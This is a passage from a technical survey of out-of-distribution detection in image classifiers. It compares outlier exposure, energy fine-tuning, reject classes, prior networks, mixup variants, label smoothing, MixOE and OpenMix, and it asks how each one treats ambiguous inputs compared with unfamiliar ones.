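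where fₖ is the softmax output for class k, y is the label of the training image x, and x′ is an outlier. With ten classes, the outlier term is 2.30 for a uniform output, which is its lowest possible value. It is 6.12 for an output that gives one class 0.99 and divides the rest evenly.

The constant λ determines how much the outliers count in the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and at these values training on outliers had a negligible effect on classification accuracy. In most of their image experiments, they started with a trained classifier and trained it on the combined loss for ten more passes through the data.

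For classifiers of small photographs, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection scraped from the web. Realistic and varied outliers worked best. With outliers made by adding noise to training images, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before. Variety mattered more than quantity. Using only 50,000 of the tiny images made almost no difference, but a CIFAR-10 classifier did clearly better with outliers from 30 classes than from 10.

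They tested on kinds of OOD input that were not among the auxiliary outliers, using the maximum softmax probability as the score. These are the average AUC-ROCs:

| Classifier's task | Ordinary training | After outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes) | 0.65 | 0.92 |
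| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The test outliers could be very different from the auxiliary ones. A house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers also became better at detecting that emojis were outliers.

### The ideal output

To see what this loss asks for, suppose that the network has unlimited data and is flexible enough to choose its output for each input separately. Let p_in(x) be the probability of the input x under the training distribution and p_out(x) its probability under the distribution of auxiliary outliers. The input then contributes

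p_in(x) · Σₖ p(k|x) (−log fₖ) + λ p_out(x) · Σₖ (1/K) (−log fₖ)

to the average loss. Both sums contain the same logarithms, so we can add their coefficients. If we also divide by p_in(x) + λp_out(x), which does not move the minimum, we get a single cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the target, so the ideal output is

fₖ(x) = w(x) p(k|x) + (1 − w(x))/K, where w(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λp_out(x)).

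*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves this result and shows that w(x) is the probability that x would have come from the training distribution if we mixed training images and outliers in the proportion 1 to λ. The ideal output is therefore a mixture of the true label distribution and a uniform one, with a larger uniform share for inputs that are common among the outliers.

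### Ties and diluted outputs

In a two-class task, let p be the true probability of one class. The ideal output for that class is 0.5 + w(p − 0.5). This equals 0.5 for a perfect tie, where p is 0.5, and for an outlier, where w is 0. A perfectly trained network therefore gives the same output for a digit that is equally likely to be a 5 or a 6 as for a photograph of a shoe, and no score computed from that output can separate them. Milder ambiguity causes the same problem. An output of 0.6 may come from a familiar input with a 60/40 split, or from a clear one with a w of 0.2.

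With more classes, complete confusion requires a tie between all of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design and the other is the same everywhere, so the correct output for a photograph of the common side is uniform over all the countries. If the auxiliary outliers are poker chips, the correct output for a chip is also uniform, even though chips are easy to tell apart from coins.

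Most ambiguous inputs are between two or three classes. For a ten-class digit classifier, the ideal outputs look like this:

| Input | w | Ideal output | Predicted entropy | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 1 | 1 for one class | 0 | 1.00 |
| Two-way tie | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Clear digit | 0.7 | 0.73, and 0.03 for each of the others | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| Two-way tie | 0.7 | 0.38 twice, and 0.03 for each of the others | 1.58 | 0.38 |
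| Outlier | 0 | 0.1 for each class | 2.30 | 0.10 |

Outliers and two-way ties are now far apart. But entropy grows with the number of classes that share the probability, so a clear digit with a w of 0.7 has higher entropy than a true tie with a w of 1. Maximum probability still correctly ranks the tie as more uncertain.

Even a little overlap between the outliers and the training distribution can make entropy misleading. The entropy of a clear digit reaches that of a two-way tie when w falls to 0.85. With λ at 0.5, this happens if the outliers produce such an image about a third as often as the training distribution does. The maximum probability of a clear digit falls below that of a two-way tie only when w is below 0.44. The gap between the top two probabilities is even more robust, because the uniform part cancels and leaves w times the true gap.

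These mistakes happen only if ordinary inputs overlap with the outliers more than ambiguous ones do. If both digits have a w of 0.7, the tie has an entropy of 1.58 and the clear digit 1.18, so entropy ranks them correctly. Ambiguous images could also overlap more than ordinary ones, for example if they are often blurred and the outliers include many blurred photographs. Entropy would then identify them more easily than before, but the outputs would be less accurate. In the table, the tied digit's output at a w of 0.7 assigns 24% of the probability to digits that nobody would see in the image. A better AUC-ROC after outlier exposure therefore does not show that the network has learned the ambiguity better.

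### When the outliers do not overlap

If the auxiliary outliers never resemble the training data, w is 1 for every in-distribution input and the ideal output is p(k|x). Outlier exposure should then not change the predictions for ambiguous inputs. Any harm researchers measure must come either from overlap between the outliers and the training data or from how a real network generalises.

Large outlier collections are likely to include some images of the classes the network is meant to recognise. *Topological Structure Learning for Weakly-Supervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes a large, completely clean set of outliers as hard to obtain. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from 80 Million Tiny Images, but this does not remove other photographs of cats and trucks. Training on those photographs as outliers teaches the network to be uncertain about things it should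 recognise.

Trying to choose more informative outliers can increase the overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an earlier method that generates artificial images near the classifier's decision boundary and trains the classifier to be uncertain about them. A good boundary between the 5s and the 6s passes through the odd-looking digits that could be either, so some of the generated images may be ambiguous. The correct output for those is a split between "5" and "6", but the method trains the classifier to give a uniform output over all ten digits. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, real and varied photographs worked much better as outliers than such generated images. For CIFAR-10, the AUC-ROC was 0.97 with the photographs and 0.90 with the generated images.

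But outliers can also be too easy to tell apart from the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a text classifier may distinguish outliers from its training texts by a superficial cue, such as formatting, and then learn little about unfamiliar content. Detection improved significantly when they processed the outliers to look more like the training data. Anyone who also cares about ambiguous inputs therefore needs outliers that are similar enough to the training data to be useful but don't resemble the ambiguous inputs.

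Generalisation can cause harm even without overlap. Emojis occur neither among house numbers nor among ordinary photographs, so p_in and p_out are both practically zero for them and the formula does not determine the output. The classifier detected emojis because training on photographs also changed its output for other images. Outlier exposure is useful because of this side effect, but it may also change the output for images inside the training distribution. An unusual 5 may get a flatter output because the network represents it somewhat like an outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that their results describe ideal solutions, and that a real network may approach them extremely slowly or be biased by its design.

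### Energy fine-tuning and reject classes

The two-class tie shows that a softmax output cannot represent ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately. Several variants of outlier exposure therefore give the network another way to signal that an input is unfamiliar.

Liu and colleagues do this with the energy score. Their training keeps the usual cross-entropy loss on labelled images but asks for no particular softmax output on outliers. Instead, it adds a penalty based on the energy E:

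λ · { mean over training images of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + mean over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x′))² }.

The constant m_in is lower than m_out. The penalty is zero when every training image has an energy of at most m_in and every outlier has an energy of at least m_out.

This works because adding the same number to all the logits changes the energy without changing the softmax output. With two classes, logits of 3 and 3 give an output of 50/50 and an energy of −3.7. Logits of −3 and −3 also give 50/50, but with an energy of 2.3. A network can therefore give an ambiguous digit the first pair of logits and a shoe the second. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal softmax output under this training is exactly p(k|x), even where outliers overlap with the training data. The energy then depends only on the probability that the input is in-distribution.

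Another option is to add a reject class for outliers. A network with K ordinary classes gets K + 1 outputs and is trained to assign every auxiliary outlier to class K + 1. If the outliers have weight λ in the loss, the ideal output is w·p(k|x) for each ordinary class and 1 − w for the reject class. We can recover the label distribution by dividing the ordinary outputs by their sum. In a two-class task, a perfectly tied digit that doesn't overlap with the outliers gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a shoe gets 0, 0 and 1.

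Hendrycks and colleagues found classifiers with a reject class less competitive at OOD detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues, however, found little difference once they matched the training procedures as far as possible. They used OpenImages, another large collection of photographs, as outliers, because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn it over offensive content. "Missed" is the share of test outliers that the detector accepts when it keeps 95% of the in-distribution images, averaged over several kinds of outlier:

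| Training and score | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Missed | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum probability | 95.2% | 53% | 77.2% | 68% |
| Outlier exposure, maximum probability | 95.1% | 15% | 77.2% | 35% |
| Energy fine-tuning, energy | 94.1% | 19% | 73.5% | 36% |
| Reject class, its probability | 95.2% | 19% | 77.6% | 31% |
| Reject class, largest ordinary output | 95.2% | 17% | 77.6% | 33% |

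All the methods that use outliers are far better than ordinary training, but none is best on both datasets. Energy fine-tuning has the lowest accuracy, which may be because it adjusted an already trained network for ten passes, while the other methods trained with outliers from the start. Liu and colleagues report that energy fine-tuning barely changed accuracy in their own experiments.

The averages don't show a difference between the scores that matters for ambiguous inputs. When the test outliers for CIFAR-10 were photographs from CIFAR-100, which are near-OOD, the reject class's own probability missed 72% of them. The largest ordinary output missed 55%, outlier exposure 54%, and an ordinary network 60%. The difference probably arises because many unfamiliar photographs look like several familiar classes at once. For example, CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks, which could pass for CIFAR-10's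 "automobile" or "truck". A score that includes uncertainty about the label therefore catches more near-OOD inputs and does better on benchmarks made of them. It will also flag familiar vehicles that people cannot identify, which such benchmarks rarely measure.

Li and colleagues measured how severe this problem can be using ImageNet photographs for which human annotators considered several labels correct. Ordinary classifiers were more uncertain about these than about other ImageNet photographs. Softmax and other logit-based scores separated the ambiguous photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's thousand classes, with an AUC-ROC of only about 0.6.

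The reject class can avoid this confusion, but only if it generalises to new kinds of outlier. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the reject class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups or skyscrapers. A hamster that isn't rejected will look like a clear porcupine or an ambiguous input, depending on the outputs for the ordinary classes.

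### Prior networks

*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) criticised training for high entropy on outliers because it makes ambiguous inputs hard to distinguish from unfamiliar ones. The paper's alternative, the prior network, predicts a distribution over possible softmax outputs. It is meant to replace an ensemble, whose members' outputs also form such a distribution, with a single network.

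The distribution is a Dirichlet, which has one positive number αₖ for each class. Its average output for class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the αₖ, and a larger α₀ concentrates the distribution more tightly around that average. With two classes, α = (50, 50) and α = (1, 1) both have an average of 50/50. Under (50, 50), the probability of "5" is almost always between 0.4 and 0.6. Under (1, 1), every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The three cases should look like this:

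| Input | Intended distribution |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | concentrated near certainty in one class |
| Ambiguous | concentrated around a split between classes |
| OOD | flat over all possible outputs |

An ordinary classifier already computes most of what this requires. If αₖ is the exponential of the logit for class k, the average output is the softmax output, and the logarithm of α₀ is the negative of the energy. Standard training fixes the average but leaves α₀ undetermined, because multiplying every αₖ by the same factor does not change the cross-entropy loss. Malinin and Gales therefore replace cross-entropy with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from a target distribution. The target is concentrated near the labelled class for a training image and is flat, with every αₖ equal to 1, for an outlier.

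Prior networks could reportedly distinguish class overlap from unfamiliarity on synthetic data and MNIST. But *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020) found that when several classes overlap strongly, existing prior networks also produce a rather flat distribution, so ambiguous inputs look like out-of-distribution ones.

One explanation is that the labels are hard, so no training image has a target concentrated around 50/50. Suppose half of our odd-looking digits are labelled "5", with the target (99, 1), and half are labelled "6", with the target (1, 99). The original loss heavily penalises a prediction that puts little weight where either target puts a lot, so the best compromise is about (0.2, 0.2), which covers both ends. This distribution means "certainly a 5 or certainly a 6", but the right answer is "a 5 half of the time".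 Its α₀ is 0.4, lower than the flat target's 2, so a system that rejects inputs with a low α₀ would reject this digit before it rejected an outlier such as a shoe.

*Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* addresses this with a new target for OOD inputs, concentrated at several corners at once, where each corner represents certainty in one class. In the two-digit example, changing only this target would not help, because the original loss already pushes the ambiguous digit towards both corners. The treatment of in-distribution inputs has to change too.

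One possibility, which *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) mentions, is to reverse the divergence. For the two digit targets, the reversed loss is lowest at their average, (50, 50), which is what an ambiguous digit should get. Soft labels would also solve the problem, because the digit's target would be (50, 50) from the start. Malinin and Gales similarly propose taking softer targets from another trained network, though these help only if that network has learned the ambiguity. *Regression Prior Networks* also notes that prior networks are only as accurate as a single network, and so typically less accurate than an ensemble.

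### What the training costs

Li and colleagues tested whether outlier exposure makes a classifier worse at its main task. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers, using three random seeds for each and a λ of 0.5. They measured accuracy under covariate shift, where the images look different but the same labels still apply. Their tests included photographs of the same classes from other collections and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise.

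Outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of OOD input but lowered accuracy by over 10% on the shifted images. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues found it almost unchanged at 95.1%. The two experiments used different outliers and networks, so the size of the loss probably depends on such choices. *Optimizing Three Critical Factors for Practical and Effective OOD Detection Fine-Tuning* (2023) also treats the trade-off between accuracy and OOD detection as a problem to solve, which suggests that it is not limited to one experiment.

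Dilution cannot explain the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. It adds the same amount to every class, so the most probable class stays the most probable unless w is exactly zero. If the top choice changes, the network's output differs from the ideal one. The network may have used some of its capacity for recognising outliers, or extended its uncertainty about them to familiar images. Either would be a reason to expect errors on ambiguous images too, because their top two classes are close and a small disturbance can change their order. Li and colleagues did not test ambiguous images separately, so the size of this effect is unknown.

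*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) provides a second example. It reviews methods that assign every pixel of a street scene to a known class and flag unknown obstacles, such as lost cargo. Shoeb and colleagues trained a network to have high entropy on objects from another photograph collection, and compared its obstacle detection with that of plain softmax entropy from the same kind of network. With this training, the area under the precision-recall curve for obstacle pixels rose from 43% to 82% on one benchmark and from 37% to 85% on another.

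However, mean intersection over union (mIoU) on the known classes fell by about 2%. For each class, this measure divides the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class by the number that belong to it or are assigned to it, then averages the results over the classes. In other experiments, Shoeb and colleagues saw drops of 1.6 and 2.5 percentage points for two methods that train on outliers. They consider this highly undesirable in many applications because known objects are far more common than unknown ones. But losing two points of mIoU may be acceptable if a car would otherwise drive into an obstacle.

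They also observe that training on outliers turns epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty. The network has seen many unknown objects in training, each with a flat target, so it treats their label as inherently uncertain. This makes entropy a more reliable sign of an OOD input, provided few familiar inputs are ambiguous. That condition may well not hold at the boundary between a road and a pavement, where a pixel could belong to either.

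Outlier exposure is still useful for detecting OOD inputs, the purpose for which Hendrycks and colleagues developed it. It improved detection for both images and text, and the networks' confidence also matched their accuracy better when some of the test inputs were OOD. A system that sends every uncertain input to the same human reviewer also has little need to distinguish ambiguous inputs from OOD ones.

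A system that has to tell ambiguous inputs from outliers can learn about outliers outside its classifier. Shoeb and colleagues describe a method, UEM, that trains a separate module on outliers and leaves the original segmentation network unchanged, so performance on known classes does not suffer. UEM came second of 25 entries on one of the obstacle benchmarks, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 94%.

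Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a separate detector works better if it also learns the classification task. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only to distinguish training images from outliers missed 23% of the test outliers, while one that learned both tasks missed 20%. They then combined the second network's familiarity estimate with the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier. The combination missed 16%, about the same as outlier exposure. This method requires two networks, but the ordinary classifier is trained without uniform targets, and its softmax output can still be used to find ambiguous inputs.

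## Training on mixed images

Outlier exposure trains a network to spread its probability over every class. For an ambiguous input, the network should divide its probability among only the two or three labels that fit. Mixup, a 2018 training method, provides many targets of this kind by averaging pairs of training images and averaging their labels in the same proportions. People use it mainly to make classifiers more accurate, but it might also train them to divide their probability between two classes when an input is ambiguous.

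### How mixup works

For each image xᵢ in a batch, the program picks another image xⱼ from the same batch at random and draws a weight λ between 0 and 1. It then trains the network on the blend

x̄ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, with the label ȳ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ,

where yᵢ and yⱼ are the two hard labels, written as lists of probabilities. Suppose xᵢ is a 5, xⱼ is a 6 and λ is 0.6. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the 5 and 50 in the 6 gets 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140. The result is a 5 with a somewhat fainter 6 laid over it, and its label gives 0.6 to "5" and 0.4 to "6". A variant called CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into the other and divides the label by area.

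The loss on this blend is lowest when the network gives 0.6 to "5" and 0.4 to "6". With hard labels, a flexible network can avoid such a split by memorising the label of each odd-looking digit. Memorising a blend's label still produces a split prediction, because that one image's label is itself split. So with mixup, overconfidence no longer lowers the training loss, at least on the blends.

The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. The constant α determines how strong the blends are:

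| α | One image contributes at least 90% | Both images contribute at least 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% of blends | 6% of blends |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | almost none | 63% |

Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in *RegMixup* that a small α, around 0.2, usually works best on held-out images, because strong blends look too different from the images the network will later classify. At that value, two thirds of the blends are near-copies of one training image. The pairs are also random, so with ten equally common digits, only one pair in 50 combines a 5 with a 6. Fewer than one training image in 700 is therefore a nearly even blend of those two digits.

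### Whether a blend looks ambiguous

Even an exact 50/50 blend is a poor imitation of an ambiguous digit, because a person may recognise both overlaid shapes without hesitation. The odd-looking 5 is a single shape that fits two labels. To produce shapes like this, makers of ambiguous test digits blend latent codes instead of pixels. A network could fit all of mixup's labels by dividing its output between two classes whenever it detects two overlaid shapes, and still be certain how to label a single stroke whose loop almost closes.

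It isn't obvious what label a blend should have. *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* (Zhao, Cao and Lin, 2022) assumes that an image mixed from several classes belongs to none of them. It treats blends as OOD inputs and gives them complementary labels, which name a class that the image does not belong to, so the network learns to lower its probability for that class. For an equal blend of a 5 and a 6, mixup trains the network to give each digit half the probability, while this method trains it to lower the probability of both. Lowering both seems reasonable for a dog laid over a truck, but if the network treated a truly ambiguous digit the same way, it would rule out the only two plausible answers.

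In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) tested whether people's judgements follow the mixing weight. They made 2,070 blends of CIFAR-10 photographs, 46 for each of the 45 pairs of classes, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. They showed these to 81 participants, named the two classes in each blend, and asked them to estimate the weight and say how confident they were in the estimate.

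Participants' median estimate was close to 50/50 for even blends, but followed a roughly S-shaped curve rather than a straight line as the weight changed. Estimates for some individual blends were far from the weights used. On average, participants judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and an even blend of a car and a bird to be 87% car. Presumably, a light object on a dark background can dominate the blend regardless of the weight.

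Participants were least confident about even blends. Their average confidence was 0.79 when one image contributed 90%, 0.72 at 75% and 0.63 at 50%. This gives some support to mixup's labels, though the total drop of 0.16 is smaller than the typical difference between participants, about 0.2. Participants were also less confident when CIFAR-10H's annotators had disagreed about both of the original photographs.

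Another 70 participants saw eleven blends of the same two photographs and picked the one they thought other people would see as an even mix. They usually chose a blend near the true midpoint. For 101 of the 249 pairs, at least one version of the task gave a midpoint that was off by 0.15 or more, but all versions showed such a shift for only 9 pairs. Much of the variation may therefore come from the task or from noise.

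These results are also hard to read as evidence about ambiguity, because estimating how much of a picture is bird and how much is cat is different from judging which of the two it shows. Eight other participants could choose among all ten classes, and they sometimes put probability on a class that was in neither photograph, whereas mixup's label would give that class zero.

Collins and colleagues also trained networks on 7,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images plus the 2,070 blends, and compared their outputs with the human votes on 3,000 other photographs. Lower is better in both columns:

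| Label on the blends | Cross-entropy against votes | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| no blends used | 2.02 | 0.28 |
| uniform over all classes | 2.16 | 0.25 |
| the mixing weight, as in mixup | 1.65 | 0.23 |
| people's average estimate of the weight | 1.78 | 0.24 |
| the estimate, softened where people were unsure | 1.48 | 0.19 |

Mixup's labels helped, and replacing them with human estimates worsened the results unless the labels also included people's uncertainty. But all these networks performed poorly. A network that always gave each of the ten classes 0.1 would have a cross-entropy of 2.30, so the one trained without blends must have been extremely confident about many of the photographs it misclassified. Mixup may have helped partly by lowering confidence on those photographs, and the average doesn't show how much of the gain came from ambiguous ones. When Collins and colleagues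 used mixup as usual, with new blends in every batch, adjusting the weights to curves fitted to human judgements made almost no difference (1.16 against 1.15).

Softened labels seem to help most when they reflect what people are unsure about, which is consistent with Pavlovic and colleagues' findings on unmixed images.

### Lower confidence is not better ranking

To detect ambiguous inputs, a network must be less certain about them than about ordinary ones. Suppose a standard network has an entropy of 0.01 on a tidy 5 and 0.10 on an odd-looking digit. After training with soft targets, the entropies might be 0.50 and 0.45. The network is less overconfident, and its calibration may well have improved, but it is now less certain about the tidy 5 than about the odd-looking digit.

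Mixup carries this risk because λ is almost never 0 or 1, so the network almost never trains on an unmixed image or a hard label. Pinto and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and measured the entropy of its predictions on 20,000 blends, ranging from one pure photograph to another. Ordinary training produced low entropy everywhere, even halfway between two classes, while mixup produced high entropy almost everywhere, including close to the pure photographs.

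Their remedy, RegMixup, keeps the unmixed image in the loss:

L = CE(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + η · CE(f(x̄), ȳ),

where CE is the cross-entropy, f the softmax output, and η is usually 1. The first term keeps the network certain about ordinary photographs, so the blends can be much stronger, and the best α rises to 10 or 20. Entropy was then low near the pure photographs and high between them. The last three columns give the AUC-ROC for detecting photographs from other collections:

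| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Mixup | 97.0% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| RegMixup | 97.5% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Mixup made the network more accurate but worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Pinto and colleagues point out that this contradicts a 2019 study by Thulasidasan and colleagues, who considered mixup's uncertainty reliable on OOD data. That study is also often cited as evidence that mixup improves calibration, and better calibration is compatible with the worse ranking in the table.

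RegMixup's entropy profile is the one we would want for ambiguous inputs, but Pinto and colleagues measured it on the same kind of blends they used for training. They treat strong blends as stand-ins for OOD inputs, and the table suggests that the uncertainty carries over to unfamiliar photographs. These tests don't establish whether it also carries over to a real photograph that could show either a cat or a dog. If it does, high entropy will again be a sign of either ambiguity or unfamiliarity.

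### What label smoothing does to the ranking

The most detailed account of how soft targets damage a ranking is about label smoothing, a simpler method that changes the label but not the image. It takes a fixed share s of each hard label and divides it evenly over all K classes. With ten classes and s = 0.1, the label "5" becomes 0.91 for "5" and 0.01 for each other digit.

In theory this should be harmless. A perfectly trained network would output (1 − s)p(k|x) + s/K, which is the ideal output under outlier exposure when w is the same for every input. Because the same formula applies to every input, inputs keep the same ranking by maximum probability.

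Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that smoothing in practice worsens the ranking of answers by confidence. They trained two networks on ImageNet and a third on street scenes, changing only the smoothing strength s between runs. Smoothing often made the networks slightly more accurate overall, but their most confident answers contained more errors. With the error rate limited to at most 1%, the ImageNet networks trained with smoothing could answer for almost none of the images.

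To see what happens on images that a network has learned less well, Xia and colleagues added about 51,000 sketches of ImageNet classes to 40,000 photographs. They then looked at the 10% of all these images on which a ResNet-50 was most confident:

| Share s | Errors among accepted photographs | Errors among accepted sketches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% |
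| 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% |

The smoothed networks also accepted more sketches, up from 1,148 with no smoothing to 2,362 at the highest setting.

The explanation starts from the gradient of the loss, which determines how training changes each logit. Under cross-entropy, the gradient for class k is the network's probability for k minus the target probability. Smoothing changes the target, which adds

s · (p(k|x) − 1/K)

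to the gradient. A positive value pushes the logit down. Take images on which a ten-class network confidently predicts "5", with an s of 0.1. If the image is certainly a 5, the extra push on the top logit is 0.09. If it is equally likely to be a 5 or a 6, the push is 0.04. If it is certainly not a 5, the value is −0.01, so the logit gets a slight push upwards. Smoothing therefore reduces confidence most where the prediction is safest.

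This wouldn't matter if predictions made with equal confidence were equally likely to be right. But real networks are overconfident on some images, and the training doesn't reduce their confidence on those images enough. The formula suggests that a network may also remain overconfident on the odd-looking 5, because if it takes the image for a clear 5, it will get less than half the correction it gets on a tidy one.

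Xia and colleagues tested the ranking of errors, not of ambiguous images. But they show a few ImageNet photographs with several possible labels, on which the smoothed network was confidently wrong and the unsmoothed one was wrong but less sure. These are selected examples, so they show that the problem occurs on ambiguous images but not how often.

Logit normalisation can undo much of the damage without retraining. After smoothing, errors tend to have higher top logits than correct predictions with the same maximum probability. The method therefore subtracts the average logit, divides each logit by the overall size of the list, and uses the largest result as the confidence score. For example, suppose a two-class network gives logits of 2 and 1 for one image and 4 and 3 for another. Softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27 for both. If we skip the subtraction and divide each logit by the square root of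 the sum of squares, the top scores are 0.89 and 0.80, so the image with the higher logits now counts as less certain. Logit normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to the unsmoothed ones and made little difference to networks trained on hard labels.

Xia and colleagues left mixup out of their experiments because it also changes the labels. Their explanation of label smoothing's effects may not apply directly to mixup, because mixup's labels depend on how the images are mixed, while label smoothing adjusts every label in the same way.

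### Blending training images with outliers

Mixup between two training images never asks for a maximum probability below 50%. That suits a two-way tie, but it is too confident for an image that shows none of the known classes. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, therefore blend training images with auxiliary outliers. Their method, MixOE, labels a blend with

ỹ = λy + (1 − λ)U,

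where y is the hard label of the training image and U is uniform over the K classes. The target confidence falls steadily from 1 for a pure training image to 1/K for a pure outlier.

The aim is to detect near-OOD inputs, such as a new species shown to a bird classifier. Zhang and colleagues held out some classes from four collections, of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, and used the held-out classes as near-OOD inputs. Pictures from the other three collections were the far-OOD inputs. The outliers were web photographs, from which they had removed 491,000 images related to any of the four subjects. Each network started from ordinary training and then had ten more passes with outliers. The table gives the change in TNR@TPR95 compared with the ordinary network, in percentage points:

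| Known classes | Near-OOD, outlier exposure | Near-OOD, MixOE | Far-OOD, outlier exposure | Far-OOD, MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −1.3 | +6.1 | +27.6 | +20.0 |
| Cars | −3.6 | +6.9 | +12.5 | +12.2 |
| Butterflies | −1.8 | +5.7 | +4.9 | +6.4 |
| Birds | −1.0 | +4.3 | +29.3 | +17.6 |

Plain outlier exposure greatly improved far-OOD detection and slightly harmed near-OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to where the images lie in the network's feature space. The web photographs surrounded the far-OOD images but missed much of the area near the known classes, where new species and new aircraft models lie. Blends fill that area. A version of MixOE that pastes rectangles, like CutMix, raised near-OOD detection further on three of the four tasks, by up to 12.8 points on cars. But the absolute detection rates stayed low. On one split of the birds, the ordinary network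 caught 23% of the new species, MixOE with averaging caught 25%, and MixOE with pasting caught 28%.

Blending only training images gave smaller gains on near-OOD inputs and rarely any on far-OOD ones. Combining mixup with outlier exposure was worse than using either alone. Accuracy fell by up to 10%, and near-OOD detection could fall 20% below that of the ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues found that mixup's blends and the pure outliers partly overlap in feature space, so the network gets contradictory targets for similar inputs. If half the targets in such a region are split evenly between "5" and "6" and half are uniform over ten digits, the best single prediction gives 0.3 to each of the two and 0.05 to each of the others. An ambiguous digit whose features fell in that region would get a similarly diluted output.

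MixOE avoids the contradiction, but its targets differ from those an ambiguous input should have. An even blend of a 5 and a photograph of a street has a target of 0.55 for "5" and 0.05 for every other digit. Training on such blends teaches the network to be less sure that something is a 5 as the evidence weakens, which is useful for a blurred or half-hidden 5. But the other digits all have the same target, so the blends give no information about which other digit a 5 could be.

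### OpenMix and the detection of errors

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenMix*, tested whether outliers can improve misclassification detection. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 300,000 random photographs as outliers, and found that ordinary outlier exposure did not improve detection. On CIFAR-100 it lowered the average AUC-ROC for separating errors from correct answers from 0.87 to 0.85. It also made the networks less confident in their correct answers, which narrowed the gap in confidence between correct answers and errors.

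They explain this with a measure called feature space uniformity, the average distance between feature vectors of the same class divided by the average distance between classes. Outlier exposure reduced it, packing each class into a tighter cluster. Tighter clusters help detect unfamiliar inputs, which often lie far from every cluster. But a misclassified photograph lies much closer to correctly classified ones, and in a tight cluster the two become hard to tell apart. The evidence is mostly a correlation between the measure and detection results across methods, so tight clusters may be only part of the cause.

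OpenMix makes two changes. It replaces the uniform target with a reject class, and it blends each outlier with a training image. A blend that is 60% a 5 and 40% a shoe gets the label 0.6 for "5" and 0.4 for "reject". These blends are meant to fill the sparse regions between clusters, where errors often lie. At test time, the confidence score is the largest probability among the ordinary classes. The figures below are averages over the three networks on CIFAR-10, and "missed" is the share of errors that get through when the threshold keeps 95% of correct answers:

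| Training | AUC-ROC for errors | Missed | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.921 | 37% | 0.0066 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.915 | 44% | 0.0077 |
| Mixup | 0.890 | 36% | 0.0104 |
| RegMixup | 0.912 | 43% | 0.0055 |
| Reject class without blending | 0.927 | 36% | 0.0066 |
| Blending with uniform targets | 0.885 | 58% | 0.0095 |
| OpenMix | 0.935 | 32% | 0.0044 |

OpenMix scores best on all three measures, and the other rows show that it needs both changes. The reject class alone has little effect. Blending with uniform targets makes the results clearly worse, even though MixOE uses the same targets successfully against near-OOD inputs. The two experiments differ in their data and in how long they train on outliers, but Zhu and colleagues expect the harm to have the same cause as the harm from outlier exposure. A method can therefore improve the detection of new bird species while making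 it harder to notice that the classifier has confused two species it was trained on.

How mixup and RegMixup compare with ordinary training depends heavily on the measure. Mixup has a much lower AUC-ROC than ordinary training but misses slightly fewer errors at the 95% threshold, though the latter difference is well within the variation between runs. RegMixup ranks its errors less well than ordinary training but has a better AURC because it makes fewer errors.

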